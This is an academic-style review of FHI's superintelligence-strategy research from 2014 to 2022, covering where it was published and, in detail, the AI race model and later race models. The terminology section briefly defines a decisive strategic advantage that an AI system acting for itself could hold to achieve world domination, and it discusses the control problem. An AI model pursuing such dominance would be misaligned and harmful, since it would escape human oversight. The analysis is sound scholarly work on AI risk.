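# Superintelligence strategy in interdisciplinary journals, 2014 to 2022

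## The institute, the journals and the terms

Superintelligence strategy is the study of how companies, governments and other actors might compete for, control and use AI systems far more capable than people. Much of its early academic literature came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford. Between 2014 and 2022, FHI's researchers published analyses of races between AI developers, the case for and against open AI research, and what the holder of an overwhelming lead in AI could do with it.

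Rivalry, secrecy and dominance are also common subjects in international relations (IR), the discipline that studies how states and other actors deal with one another. Yet most of the best-known papers appeared in *AI & Society* and *Global Policy*, two journals that take work from many fields, rather than in leading IR journals. Where the papers were published is well documented, but no public record shows which journals the authors tried first or whether any rejected them, so most explanations are guesswork.

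### The institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years, with funding from James Martin through what is now the Oxford Martin School. Sandberg (2024), a long-standing member, wrote its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* and warned that the account is his own perspective and neither unbiased nor complete. He gives philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics as examples of the disciplines from which Bostrom recruited, but does not mention international relations among them.

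The early institute had three salaried researchers besides its director, and its first major project, funded by the European Union, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement. AI gradually became its main subject. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, which are risks that could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014 and which made the New York Times bestseller list. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff.

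Work on politics and governance gained its own institutions in stages, and the sources disagree slightly about the dates. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety work, recommended $1.5 million for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on long-term AI policy. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, says the centre was founded in 2015, while Sandberg says it started in 2016. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics who had set up a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale, joined FHI in 2017 to establish its Governance of AI Program. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) says it succeeded both groups. It gives 2018 as its founding year and 2021 as the year it left Oxford to become an independent non-profit.

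Sandberg writes that GovAI left to escape restrictions imposed by the Philosophy Faculty, FHI's administrative home. When it announced the change, GovAI said that DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior role and the university would not let him hold both posts. The two explanations are compatible, since a rigid rule on dual appointments is arguably one of the restrictions Sandberg complains about. For counting publications, the date of the split matters more than the reason, because an article that Dafoe's team published before it is FHI work, while one from 2022 may not be, even with the same names on it.

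The faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* (2024) quotes the institute's closing statement, which gives the same account. Neither includes the faculty's side.

Sandberg says that FHI's approach "did not optimize for standard academic reward" and that its members preferred to reach policymakers, entrepreneurs and particular research communities. That fits with a preference for policy journals, but he also recalls that in the lean early years the staff felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic. He was describing a general ethos, not explaining any particular submission, so his remarks are not evidence of why a given paper went to a given journal.

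### The journals

*Global Policy* is a quarterly that began in 2010. Durham University houses the journal and publishes it with Wiley, a large commercial academic publisher. The journal's editors describe it in their *Editorial Statement & Background* as an interdisciplinary journal in which academics and practitioners analyse global risks and collective action problems, and they hope for readers in government, business and universities. Sandberg's notes list at least five articles there by FHI researchers, from Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk to a 2022 paper on the governance of global catastrophic risks. The two that matter most for superintelligence strategy are Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) and *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

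*AI & Society* is older, dating from 1987, and Springer, another large academic publisher, produces it. It describes itself as "strongly interdisciplinary" and concerned with the social side of information technology: its design, use, management and policy, and their cultural, economic and philosophical implications. Besides refereed articles, it publishes position papers, debates and short communications. Its editor, Karamjit Gill, used an editorial, *Artificial super intelligence* (2016), to ask what would happen to work, the state and democracy if AI machines took over. The institute's race model appeared in the journal's 2016 volume.

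Both are interdisciplinary journals in the sense that they are refereed, accept work from several disciplines, and do not require papers to contribute to the theory of any one discipline. A *core IR journal* is a leading refereed journal of international relations or of security studies, the branch of the field that studies war, weapons and threats. The standard examples are *International Organization*, *International Security*, *International Studies Quarterly*, *Journal of Conflict Resolution* and *Security Studies*.

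The boundary is open to dispute. No authority keeps an official list of core journals, and *Global Policy*'s editors count international relations and international political economy among its fields, so a librarian could reasonably shelve it under IR. If it is an IR journal, Bostrom published in one twice within three years, and there is much less of a puzzle. The narrower definition depends on what a journal requires of a paper. A paper for *International Organization* normally has to engage with an existing debate among IR scholars and advance it, whereas a paper for *Global Policy* can start from a practical problem and never mention those debates. The difference is one of degree, and some articles would meet either standard.

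*Journal of Strategic Studies*, a specialist security studies journal, is also hard to classify. It belongs in the core on a broad reading, but not on a stricter one that includes only the few most prestigious titles. The question arises because FHI's researchers also published outside the interdisciplinary journals. GovAI lists *International Organization* among the places its people have published, and a longer version of the same text, in Fundit's *Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*, adds *Journal of Strategic Studies*. Two security studies articles from the group are close enough in subject to compare with Bostrom's papers. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe published *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* in *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2019, and Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe published *The Logic of Strategic Assets* in *Security Studies* in 2021.

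### The terms

Bostrom and his colleagues brought their own vocabulary, little of which comes from international relations.

A *superintelligence* is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all areas that matter. Even the best chess program does not qualify, because it does only one thing. The word describes only what the system can do, not whether it is obedient, benevolent or conscious. Superintelligence was hypothetical during these years, and researchers described it that way. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) calls it a "speculative prospect" in its first sentence.

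An *AI race* is a competition to build a powerful AI first, in which competitors can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. Two firms hurrying to release a product are racing in the ordinary sense, but FHI's researchers cared about races in which hurry makes a disaster more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) also uses the phrase "arms race", which can mislead a reader from security studies, because the competitors in the paper are development teams that need not be states or be building a weapon.

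A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. The holder could be a government, a company or an AI system acting for itself. This is far more than strategists usually mean by an advantage, such as having the best air force in the world. The definition comes from *Superintelligence*. Bostrom uses the phrase in the openness article without defining it, so a political scientist new to the term would have had to guess how large an advantage it meant or consult the book.

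A *singleton* is a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says this agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a self-enforcing moral code that everyone had adopted. All of these could solve global coordination problems such as arms races. A world government is therefore only one type of singleton, and it would not count as one if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. He listed both benefits and dangers, the main danger being that a whole civilisation turns bad if its singleton does.

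The last two terms mean different things, though people conflate them. A decisive strategic advantage is a position that one actor holds over the others, while a singleton is a way of organising the world. The first can lead to the second if the leader uses its superiority to stop anyone catching up. But a singleton could also arise by agreement, without any actor ever having been dominant, and an actor with the advantage might decline to use it. IR scholars have older words for these ideas. They call a system with no authority above its states *anarchy*, and a singleton is more or less what would end it.

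The remaining pair of terms comes from the openness article. The *control problem* is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. The *political problem* is how to ensure that those whom advanced AI empowers use it for the common good. Solving one does not solve the other. For example, an AI that perfectly carried out a dictator's wishes would solve the control problem but fail catastrophically on the political one. Sandberg describes the institute reaching much the same view in practice. It came to think that working out how to build safe AI might not be enough, so it added governance to safety as a focus of its research. The political problem is closer to international relations than the control problem is.

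### From working paper to print

Most of these works circulated for months or years before a journal published them, so bibliographies can give different years for the same paper.

Authors usually first post a working paper or technical report. FHI had its own numbered series, and each report carried a notice that the views were the authors' and not necessarily the institute's. Authors then submit the paper to a journal. An interested editor sends it to referees, specialists who advise whether to reject it, ask for changes or accept it. After acceptance, the publisher puts the article online and later assigns it to an issue with a volume and page numbers. Readers can cite it at any of these stages.

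*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, spent ten months in peer review and revision at the journal *Futures*. The journal received the text on 4 September 2014 and a revised version on 11 July 2015. It accepted the review a week later and published it online three weeks after that. The dates do not show how much of the ten months was spent by the referees and how much by the author.

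For the openness paper the trail is clear at one end only. It existed by April 2016, on the Future of Life Institute's list of publications, and Bostrom issued it that year as an FHI technical report of 26 pages. *Global Policy* accepted it on 25 November 2016, the web page that FHI kept for *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* announced the acceptance in December, and the article went online on 9 February 2017 and into the issue of May 2017. Oxford's repository entry for the article gives no date of submission. The time in review is therefore unknown, and so is whether another journal had seen the paper first. (The footer of the published version pairs volume 8 with the year 2019. That looks like a typesetting slip, and 2017 is the right year.)

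Some papers took another route. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's paper had reached version 4.3 by 2018 and was published as a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume in 2020. Toby Ord, also at FHI, had a draft on the lessons of the atomic bomb by April 2016. Kumar reports that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had accepted it, but eight years later Sandberg cites it only as a GovAI paper of 2022, so the *Bulletin* may not have published it.

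The table lists the main works in order of first appearance. It gives both years where a technical report came before the journal version.

| Work | Authors | Outlet | Year | Kind of outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Racing to the Precipice* | Armstrong and colleagues | *AI & Society*, vol. 31 | 2016 (report 2013) | Interdisciplinary journal |
| *Superintelligence* | Bostrom | Oxford University Press | 2014 | Book from a university press |
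| *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* | Bostrom | *Global Policy*, vol. 8 | 2017 (report 2016) | Interdisciplinary journal |
| *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* | Bostrom | *Global Policy*, vol. 10 | 2019 | Interdisciplinary journal |
| *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* | Garfinkel and Dafoe | *Journal of Strategic Studies* | 2019 | Security studies journal; core IR on a broad reading |
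| *The Logic of Strategic Assets* | Ding and Dafoe | *Security Studies* | 2021 | Security studies journal; core IR |

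## The race model in AI & Society

Armstrong and colleagues studied what makes a race to build AI more or less likely to end in disaster, but did not estimate how likely a disaster is. They assumed that a team can get ahead by skimping on precautions, built a small mathematical game on that assumption, and solved it under different assumptions about what the teams know. Their best-known conclusion, that more information makes the race more dangerous, is partly right but holds less generally than their abstract suggests.

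### The set-up

The model has n teams. Each has a capability, c, which stands for everything that makes it good at building AI. Capabilities are random and independent, with every value between 0 and a maximum, μ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

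Once a team wins, the outcome depends only on its safety level, s. The AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity could exceed 1, in which case a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but the model excludes this case.

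The parameter μ is the difference in ability between the weakest possible team and the strongest, and it determines how much ability matters relative to risk-taking. Safety runs from 0 to 1, so a team that abandons every precaution gains one point of score. That point is small next to the usual differences in ability if μ is 10, but far larger than them if μ is 0.1. Most of the examples below use μ = 1.5, so dropping all precautions adds as much to a team's score as moving up two-thirds of the full range of ability.

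The teams end up in a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach this point in practice through what they call a ratchet, in which each team reduces its safety a little, the others respond by reducing theirs, and the process continues until nobody wants to cut further. They calculate the equilibrium directly, without modelling these steps.

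### No information

In one version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman argued in 2013 that this was close to the real position of AI researchers, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would succeed.

The teams are identical, so they all choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε.

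- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so swapping one for the other is worth es. The total gain is εes/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. The total loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so es/μ = 1/n. That gives

s = μ/(en) if μ < en, and s = 1 otherwise.

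The probability of disaster is 1 − s, which equals 1 − μ/(en) when μ is below en and zero otherwise. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the risk is 25%.

### Private information

In the private-information version of the model, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Its safety level can depend on x, so the equilibrium is a rule, s(x), instead of a single number. "Racing to the Precipice" assumes that more capable teams still end up with higher scores, since otherwise a team could gain by destroying some of its own capability. The most capable team therefore wins, so a team with capability x wins with probability (x/μ)^(n−1), the chance that all n − 1 rivals are less capable.

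A team that cuts its safety by ε overtakes rivals slightly more capable than itself. How many it overtakes depends on how steeply scores rise with capability. That slope is 1 − s′(x), where s′(x) is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The team's chance of winning goes up by

ε(n − 1)x^(n−2) / [(1 − s′(x))μ^(n−1)].

As before, each unit of that chance is worth es(x), and the loss is ε times the probability of winning anyway. Setting gain equal to loss and cancelling leaves

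e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x)).

A straight line through the origin solves this equation:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

Strong teams can afford to be careful and weak ones gamble. To find the overall risk, the authors average 1 − s(x) over the likely capability of the winner, who is the best of n random draws. The result is

1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ < en − e + 1, and

(en − e + 1)^n / ((n + 1)μ^n) otherwise.

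(The numerator in the first line is a product, n times μ. In plain-text copies of the report it can look like μ to the power n.)

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, the rule is s(x) = x/2. The higher of two draws between 0 and 1.5 averages 1, so the winner's safety averages 0.5 and the risk is 50%, which matches the formula.

### Public information

When every team knows every other team's capability, only the two most capable teams matter. Let Δ be the difference between their capabilities. The leading team wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken.

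If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore doesn't overtake as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, that is, s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

If two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9 and e = 0.5, the gap is 0.3 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To win, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety level to just below 0.3. Winning would then be worth about 0.3 to it, and the leader's victory is worth half of 0.6, also 0.3, so it has nothing to gain by overtaking. At e = 1, the leader could keep a safety level of only 0.3, and the race would carry a 70% risk of disaster.

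*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) confirms the leader's choice of safety level as a limiting case of a more general model. It also gives the runner-up's safety level, which is (1 − e) times the leader's. At e = 1, the runner-up takes no precautions and still loses. Whenever the capability gap is smaller than e, these choices give the two teams equal scores, so the solution depends on the more capable team winning ties.

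Averaging over all possible gaps gives an overall risk of

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e, and

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)μ^n) otherwise.

For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1.5, the second line is 1 − 0.5 + 0.125/6.75, or about 52%.

### What raises the risk

The table gives the probability of disaster for several settings, calculated from the formulas above.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
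|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

These numbers are high, but they are not forecasts. No one has measured μ or e for any real race, and the scale on which safety trades against capability was invented for the model. The useful results are the comparisons between rows and columns.

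Risk is lower when capability matters more in the race, whatever the teams know. When μ is close to zero, capability hardly matters and the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues doubted that anyone could do much to change μ, since the technology largely determines it. Their best suggestion was to steer research towards approaches in which skimping on safety brings little advantage.

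Lower enmity also reduces risk, as one would expect. In the two-team race with μ = 1.5, halving enmity removes the risk entirely when neither team has information and cuts it by a third or more in the other cases. "Racing to the Precipice" sums this up as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs" and describes enmity as easier to influence, through trust between groups, shared technology, joint projects or common aims.

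When information is private, reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk of disaster only so far, a limit that "Racing to the Precipice" does not discuss. With two teams and μ = 1.5, the risk falls only to about 15% as enmity approaches zero. A team of middling capability that raised its safety would often lose to a weaker team taking more risk, so it keeps its own risk up even when it barely minds who wins. With public information, the risk falls towards zero as enmity does.

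Adding teams usually increases the danger. Armstrong and colleagues say that it "strictly" does so with no information or public information, which is slightly too strong. With no information, e = 0.5 and μ = 1.5, the risk is zero for two or three teams and rises to 25% with four.

With private information, adding teams can instead reduce the risk. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, two teams run a 3% risk and five run about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in this case and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. The crossover comes at a μ of about 3.8. The authors still recommended encouraging groups to merge rather than splitting them up. Splitting would help only in very specific situations, and someone would have to ensure that the separated teams did not remember one another's capabilities.

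### Does information make the race more dangerous?

According to the abstract, the more teams know about one another's capabilities and their own, "the more the danger increases". The authors call this an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm from spreading true information.

The claim is partly right, in that the no-information case is never more dangerous than the other two, for any number of teams or level of enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that, in their two-player version, the no-information case is always at least as safe as private information.

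Moving from private to public information makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer, so the overall effect depends on how common each kind is. In a two-team race with e = 1 and μ = 1.5, a leader with capability 1.2 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk. If the teams then learn each other's capabilities and the rival has 0.9, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. If the rival has 0.3 instead, the leader raises its safety level to 0.9 and the risk falls to 10%.

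At e = 1 the two effects cancel exactly for any μ up to 1, and public information is more dangerous when μ is above 1. At lower enmity, public information is safer over a range of μ. With two teams and e = 0.5, this range extends up to μ = 5/3. This is why the second row of the table has 33% for private information and 30% for public, while the order is reversed in the last row. At e = 0.1 the range extends to about μ = 4.1.

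The body of "Racing to the Precipice" acknowledges most of this. It notes that public information can be safer when both μ and enmity are low, and suggests encouraging teams to share more in those conditions. It also explains why the order reverses at high μ. Under private information, a disaster usually requires a weak winner, so all n teams must be weak, and the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μ^n. Under public information, a disaster requires only that the top two teams be close, and that probability shrinks much more slowly, as 1/μ. The abstract and conclusion, which are the parts most people read, omit the qualification.

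Emery-Xu and colleagues make the more serious criticism, which is that in the original model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In their version, a team's chance of winning rises with its lead, at a rate they call *decisiveness*. The original model is the extreme case in which decisiveness is infinite. In their main illustration (enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44), public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above 6. At a decisiveness of 6, a team with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, so a moderate amount of luck is enough to reverse the original result, at least for those settings.

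When two teams know that they are nearly level and that the smallest advantage will decide the race, each has a very strong reason to cut corners on safety. If luck also matters, a small advantage only slightly improves a team's chance of winning, so neither wants to sacrifice much safety for it.

Later economic work supports a similar conclusion about secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

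### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption that the team with the highest score always wins affects more than the information result. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 post on LessWrong (an online forum with many readers who worry about AI risk), traces the race to the bottom to this assumption. Under it, a team just behind can turn certain defeat into certain victory by giving up a tiny amount of safety, and the prize always justifies that sacrifice.

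The post removes this cliff and derives a general condition. A team should shift effort from safety to speed only if

In the race model, a team gains by taking more risk with safety if the proportional fall in its chance of a safe AI, divided by the proportional rise in its chance of winning, is less than the share of its expected value that it loses if the rival wins.

In the no-information case, this inequality gives s = μ/(en), the equilibrium derived above, so the post is right that the 2013 model is a special case. The inequality also covers cases in which racing makes no sense. If the rival is careful enough, a team that mainly wants to avoid disaster does better by slowing down and letting the rival win. The original model includes such a case under public information, where the runner-up lets a safer leader win because overtaking would require more risk than victory is worth.

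The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster and that no one comes second with a useful product. A comment under the 2018 post objects that a firm that is not first to market can still capture a lot of value, which lowers the stakes. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too and find that the race becomes more dangerous, because each side bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. These corrections have opposite effects, and it isn't obvious which is larger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that giving every firm zero after a disaster implies that the disaster hits them all equally, which fits human extinction much better than a product failure that ruins one company.

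All teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time, and can't revise them. Real developers make thousands of such decisions over years while watching one another. A team that came to think disaster was close might suddenly spend far more on safety, but the model doesn't allow for this. Teams can choose full safety, but they can't stop building. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms instead decide when to stop, and if the danger is high relative to profits, they want to stop if and only if their rivals do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites Armstrong and colleagues for the premise that racing sacrifices safety for speed, but rejects the view that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does.

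The assumption that all teams have equal enmity matters under public information. The leader chooses its safety level so that the runner-up has no reason to overtake, so only the runner-up's enmity affects that choice. With a gap of 0.3, a leader with zero enmity can maintain a safety level of only 0.3 against a runner-up with enmity of 1. If their enmity levels are swapped, the leader can maintain total safety. The model therefore implies that efforts to reassure teams should start with the one in second place.

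The model assumes a linear trade-off between speed and safety: each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one point and removes the same amount of risk. This assumption is probably wrong, and it leads the model to overstate the risk at low levels of safety. Some precautions prevent a lot of harm while barely slowing a team, and others make the product work better, so a racing team would keep both kinds. It would still drop the precautions that slow it most, so a milder version of the race would remain. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the linear assumption, so their results do not test it.

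A scholar of international relations would be bothered most by the omission of governments, treaties and verification. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements to move away from the equilibrium, but their game has no means of making or enforcing one. Some arithmetic with their formulas suggests when an agreement would be hard to keep. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1.5, the equilibrium with no information is worth 0.375 to each team, and a promise of total safety kept by both would be worth 0.5. A team that cheated optimally would get only about 0.51, so a small penalty would deter it. If the capabilities are instead public, at 1.2 and 0.9, the weaker team gets nothing when both keep the promise and almost 0.7 when it cheats. An agreement between close rivals who know each other's capabilities would therefore need much stiffer penalties.

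However, the model includes only the harm that information does, so it does not settle the case against transparency. Inspectors who can measure a team's capability may well be able to see its safety practices too, and an agreement that nobody can check is worth little. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications in another footnote. They say that one could make knowledge of capabilities fuzzy, vary enmity between teams, add uncertainty about safety levels, or let the race unfold over time, but that the simple model is "enough to gain useful insights". For the journal version, they added a sentence to the abstract that makes the practical lessons conditional on the results persisting "in more realistic models and analysis". There is good reason to expect the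 results about enmity and the importance of capability to persist, since they follow from incentives that most variants share, but there is not the same reason to expect this of the ranking of private and public information.

### The discussion on LessWrong

A 2013 LessWrong thread, *A model of AI development*, discussed the report. Most of the comments were about what the model left out. One reader wondered what would happen over several rounds, in which each team's decisions would reveal what it believed about capabilities and risks, and compared the problem to a bank run, where either everyone stays calm or everyone rushes to withdraw their money. If AI races behaved like bank runs, reassurance alone might be enough to make them safer. Armstrong and colleagues, however, find one equilibrium in each case, so only a change in the underlying conditions can make the race safer.

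Another commenter complained that the model includes the savings from skimping on safety but not the damage to a company's reputation. Cars have air bags and bumpers, the commenter argued, because manufacturers and their customers care about more than price. The commenter also suspected that people who want to recruit others to help prevent an AI catastrophe could choose parameters that give a frightening answer. The objection about reputation is fair for ordinary products, which firms sell repeatedly to customers who remember, but it has less force for a single disaster that no customers survive. Someone else replied that organisations can also protect their reputations by covering things up, citing the Soviet silence after Chernobyl.

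A third worry was that a company might not understand which precautions it needed. Its researchers could work without safeguards because they believed a separate team with remote kill switches had the risk under control. In the model, each team knows its own safety level exactly, so any team that neglects safety does so knowingly.

One reader doubted the zero-risk result and attributed it to a simplification and a first-order approximation. The reader was right about the simplification. Zero risk is possible only because s = 1 is defined as total safety, which no real engineering project attains. The approximation does not produce the result, since ε is used only to find the point at which a team stops gaining from further cuts to safety.

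The last comment was that the paper would be handy whenever people complained that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit in California, was too secretive. The paper supports secrecy less than it appears to. The model's safest case requires that teams not know their own capabilities, and secrecy cannot bring that about. Secrecy can turn public information into private information, but whether that reduces the danger depends on μ, on enmity and on how much luck decides the race.

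## Later race models and the journals that published them

Economists, computer scientists and political scientists have reworked the race model since 2016. One version appeared in *AI & Society*, as the original had, another appeared in a computer science journal, and a third is still a draft. The version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is an example of a race model that a core IR journal accepted.

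### Who bothers to compete

Armstrong and colleagues fixed the number of teams in advance, whereas Naudé and Dimitri, economists at Maastricht and Siena, asked how many would choose to enter the race. Their article, *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, appeared in *AI & Society* in 2020 (volume 35, pages 367–379). They had circulated an earlier version in August 2018 as a discussion paper of the Institute of Labor Economics in Bonn. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean an AI that can apply human-like intelligence to any problem.

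In their model, teams choose how much to spend, and the losers don't get their money back. Economists call this an all-pay contest. If team i spends x_i and its rival spends x_j, team i wins with probability

a_i x_i / (b_i + x_i + x_j).

Here a_i is the team's highest possible chance of winning, and b_i measures how hard the research is for it. The prize is worth 1 and each unit of spending costs c_i. Naudé and Dimitri assume that a team wants the best chance of winning it can get without expecting to lose money. A team breaks even when the two teams' combined spending reaches its "competition coefficient", a_i/c_i − b_i.

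The team with the highest coefficient spends that amount, and the others stay out. Suppose two teams both have b = 0.2 and c = 0.5, but a is 0.8 for one and 0.6 for the other. Their coefficients are 1.4 and 1.0. The stronger team spends 1.4 and wins with probability 70%. The weaker team stays out because it would lose money on any spending. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of teams racing for AGI is unlikely to be very large, which would usually be good news in the 2016 model.

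The conclusion depends on the odd assumption that the stronger team spends until its expected profit is zero. If it seeks profit instead, it spends only 0.3, and the weaker team enters, spends 0.7 and becomes more likely to win (35% against 20%). Naudé and Dimitri also work out this case, which gives much less reason to expect a small field.

A bigger change is that teams in this model choose how much to spend but not how careful to be, so the model cannot produce a race to the bottom on safety. Safety enters only through a proposed tax on the winner, which rises to 100% for the least friendly AGI. In the example above, a tax of 87.5% or more would keep even the stronger team out of the race. But the tax would matter little to a company if its AGI caused a catastrophe.

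They also recommend second prizes for useful results that fall short of AGI. In their algebra, a tax is a negative second prize, so the tax reduces spending on AGI, while the second prize increases it and makes AGI more likely. They hope that higher spending would price out weaker teams and improve quality, but nothing in the model makes AGI safer when teams spend more on it.

### How long the race lasts

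The next model came from computer scientists at universities in Middlesbrough, Lisbon and Brussels. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) used evolutionary game theory, which models what happens when competitors copy whichever strategies are doing well. This requires less of the competitors than a Nash equilibrium does, because they don't have to work out the best reply to everyone else.

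Developers in this model either follow safety precautions or ignore them. Ignoring them is faster but risks a setback and a reprimand for unsafe behaviour. Han and colleagues work out separately which behaviour is best for society and which one spreads. Regulation is needed only where the two differ.

The answer depends on how soon someone can win. In a short race, developers who ignore safety are bound to win, and under some conditions this harms society. In a long race, society would sometimes gain if developers took more risks than they do. The results hold with more than two competitors, and when a setback hurts everyone instead of only the developer responsible.

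In Armstrong and colleagues' model, delay does society no harm, so total safety is always the best outcome. They therefore could not have found that developers were being too careful. Counting the benefits lost by going slowly is an improvement, at least for products whose failures people can recover from.

The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published *To Regulate or Not* in 2020, in a special track on AI and society unconnected with the journal of that name. By then the paper's subtitle had changed from "the race for AI supremacy" to "an idealised AI race", which is more modest and accurate. Writing for a general audience, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) advised regulators to estimate how long each race will last and prioritise those due to end soonest. That is sensible if anyone can make the estimate, but forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

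### When to deploy

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets the competitors wait, unlike the 2016 model. Two countries each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each may move up a level at the end of any period. In each period they can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology they know how to build, or (from level 2 up) deploy a weaker version that they understand better. At level 3 the technology is safe and certain to work. A disaster lowers both countries' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which represents the countries' enmity and is less than 1.

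One of the main results is that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In an example with enmity of 0.3, one country starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%, both countries hold back, and they deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both immediately deploy the most powerful version they have. With the example's other settings, a safety advance that cut the risk of each such deployment from 21% to 16% would raise the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to about 17%.

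These figures hold only if the countries settle on the safest equilibrium available, so real rivals might do worse. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a partial safety advance until it is large enough to reduce the risk substantially. They do not say that safety research is generally harmful. At high enmity, countries may be deploying their riskiest technology anyway, so making it safer is more likely to help.

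The other main result concerns close races. If two countries are tied at level 2 and both wait, one eventually wins safely, so each expects to lose e/2. Suppose one instead deploys the weaker version, which has probability p of ending the race and includes a probability δ of disaster. Ending the race avoids an average loss of e/2, and a disaster means a loss of 1, so deploying is worthwhile only if pe is greater than 2δ. Below that threshold, and under some conditions on the other settings, the race carries no risk.

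When pe is somewhat above the threshold, a tie is more dangerous than a race with a clear leader, because the laggard waits until it has caught up. At higher values of pe, the race with a clear leader is more dangerous, because the laggard is desperate and capable enough to gamble on technology it barely understands.

This seems to contradict the 2016 model, in which a close race between teams that know each other's capabilities is the most dangerous kind. Part of the difference is that a laggard that catches up in the later model has also learned something and can get the same performance at less risk, so the model does not isolate the effect of a narrower gap. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a preprint on a study approved at Han's university, reports experimental evidence for the behaviour in its title, which is at least consistent with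 the desperate laggard.

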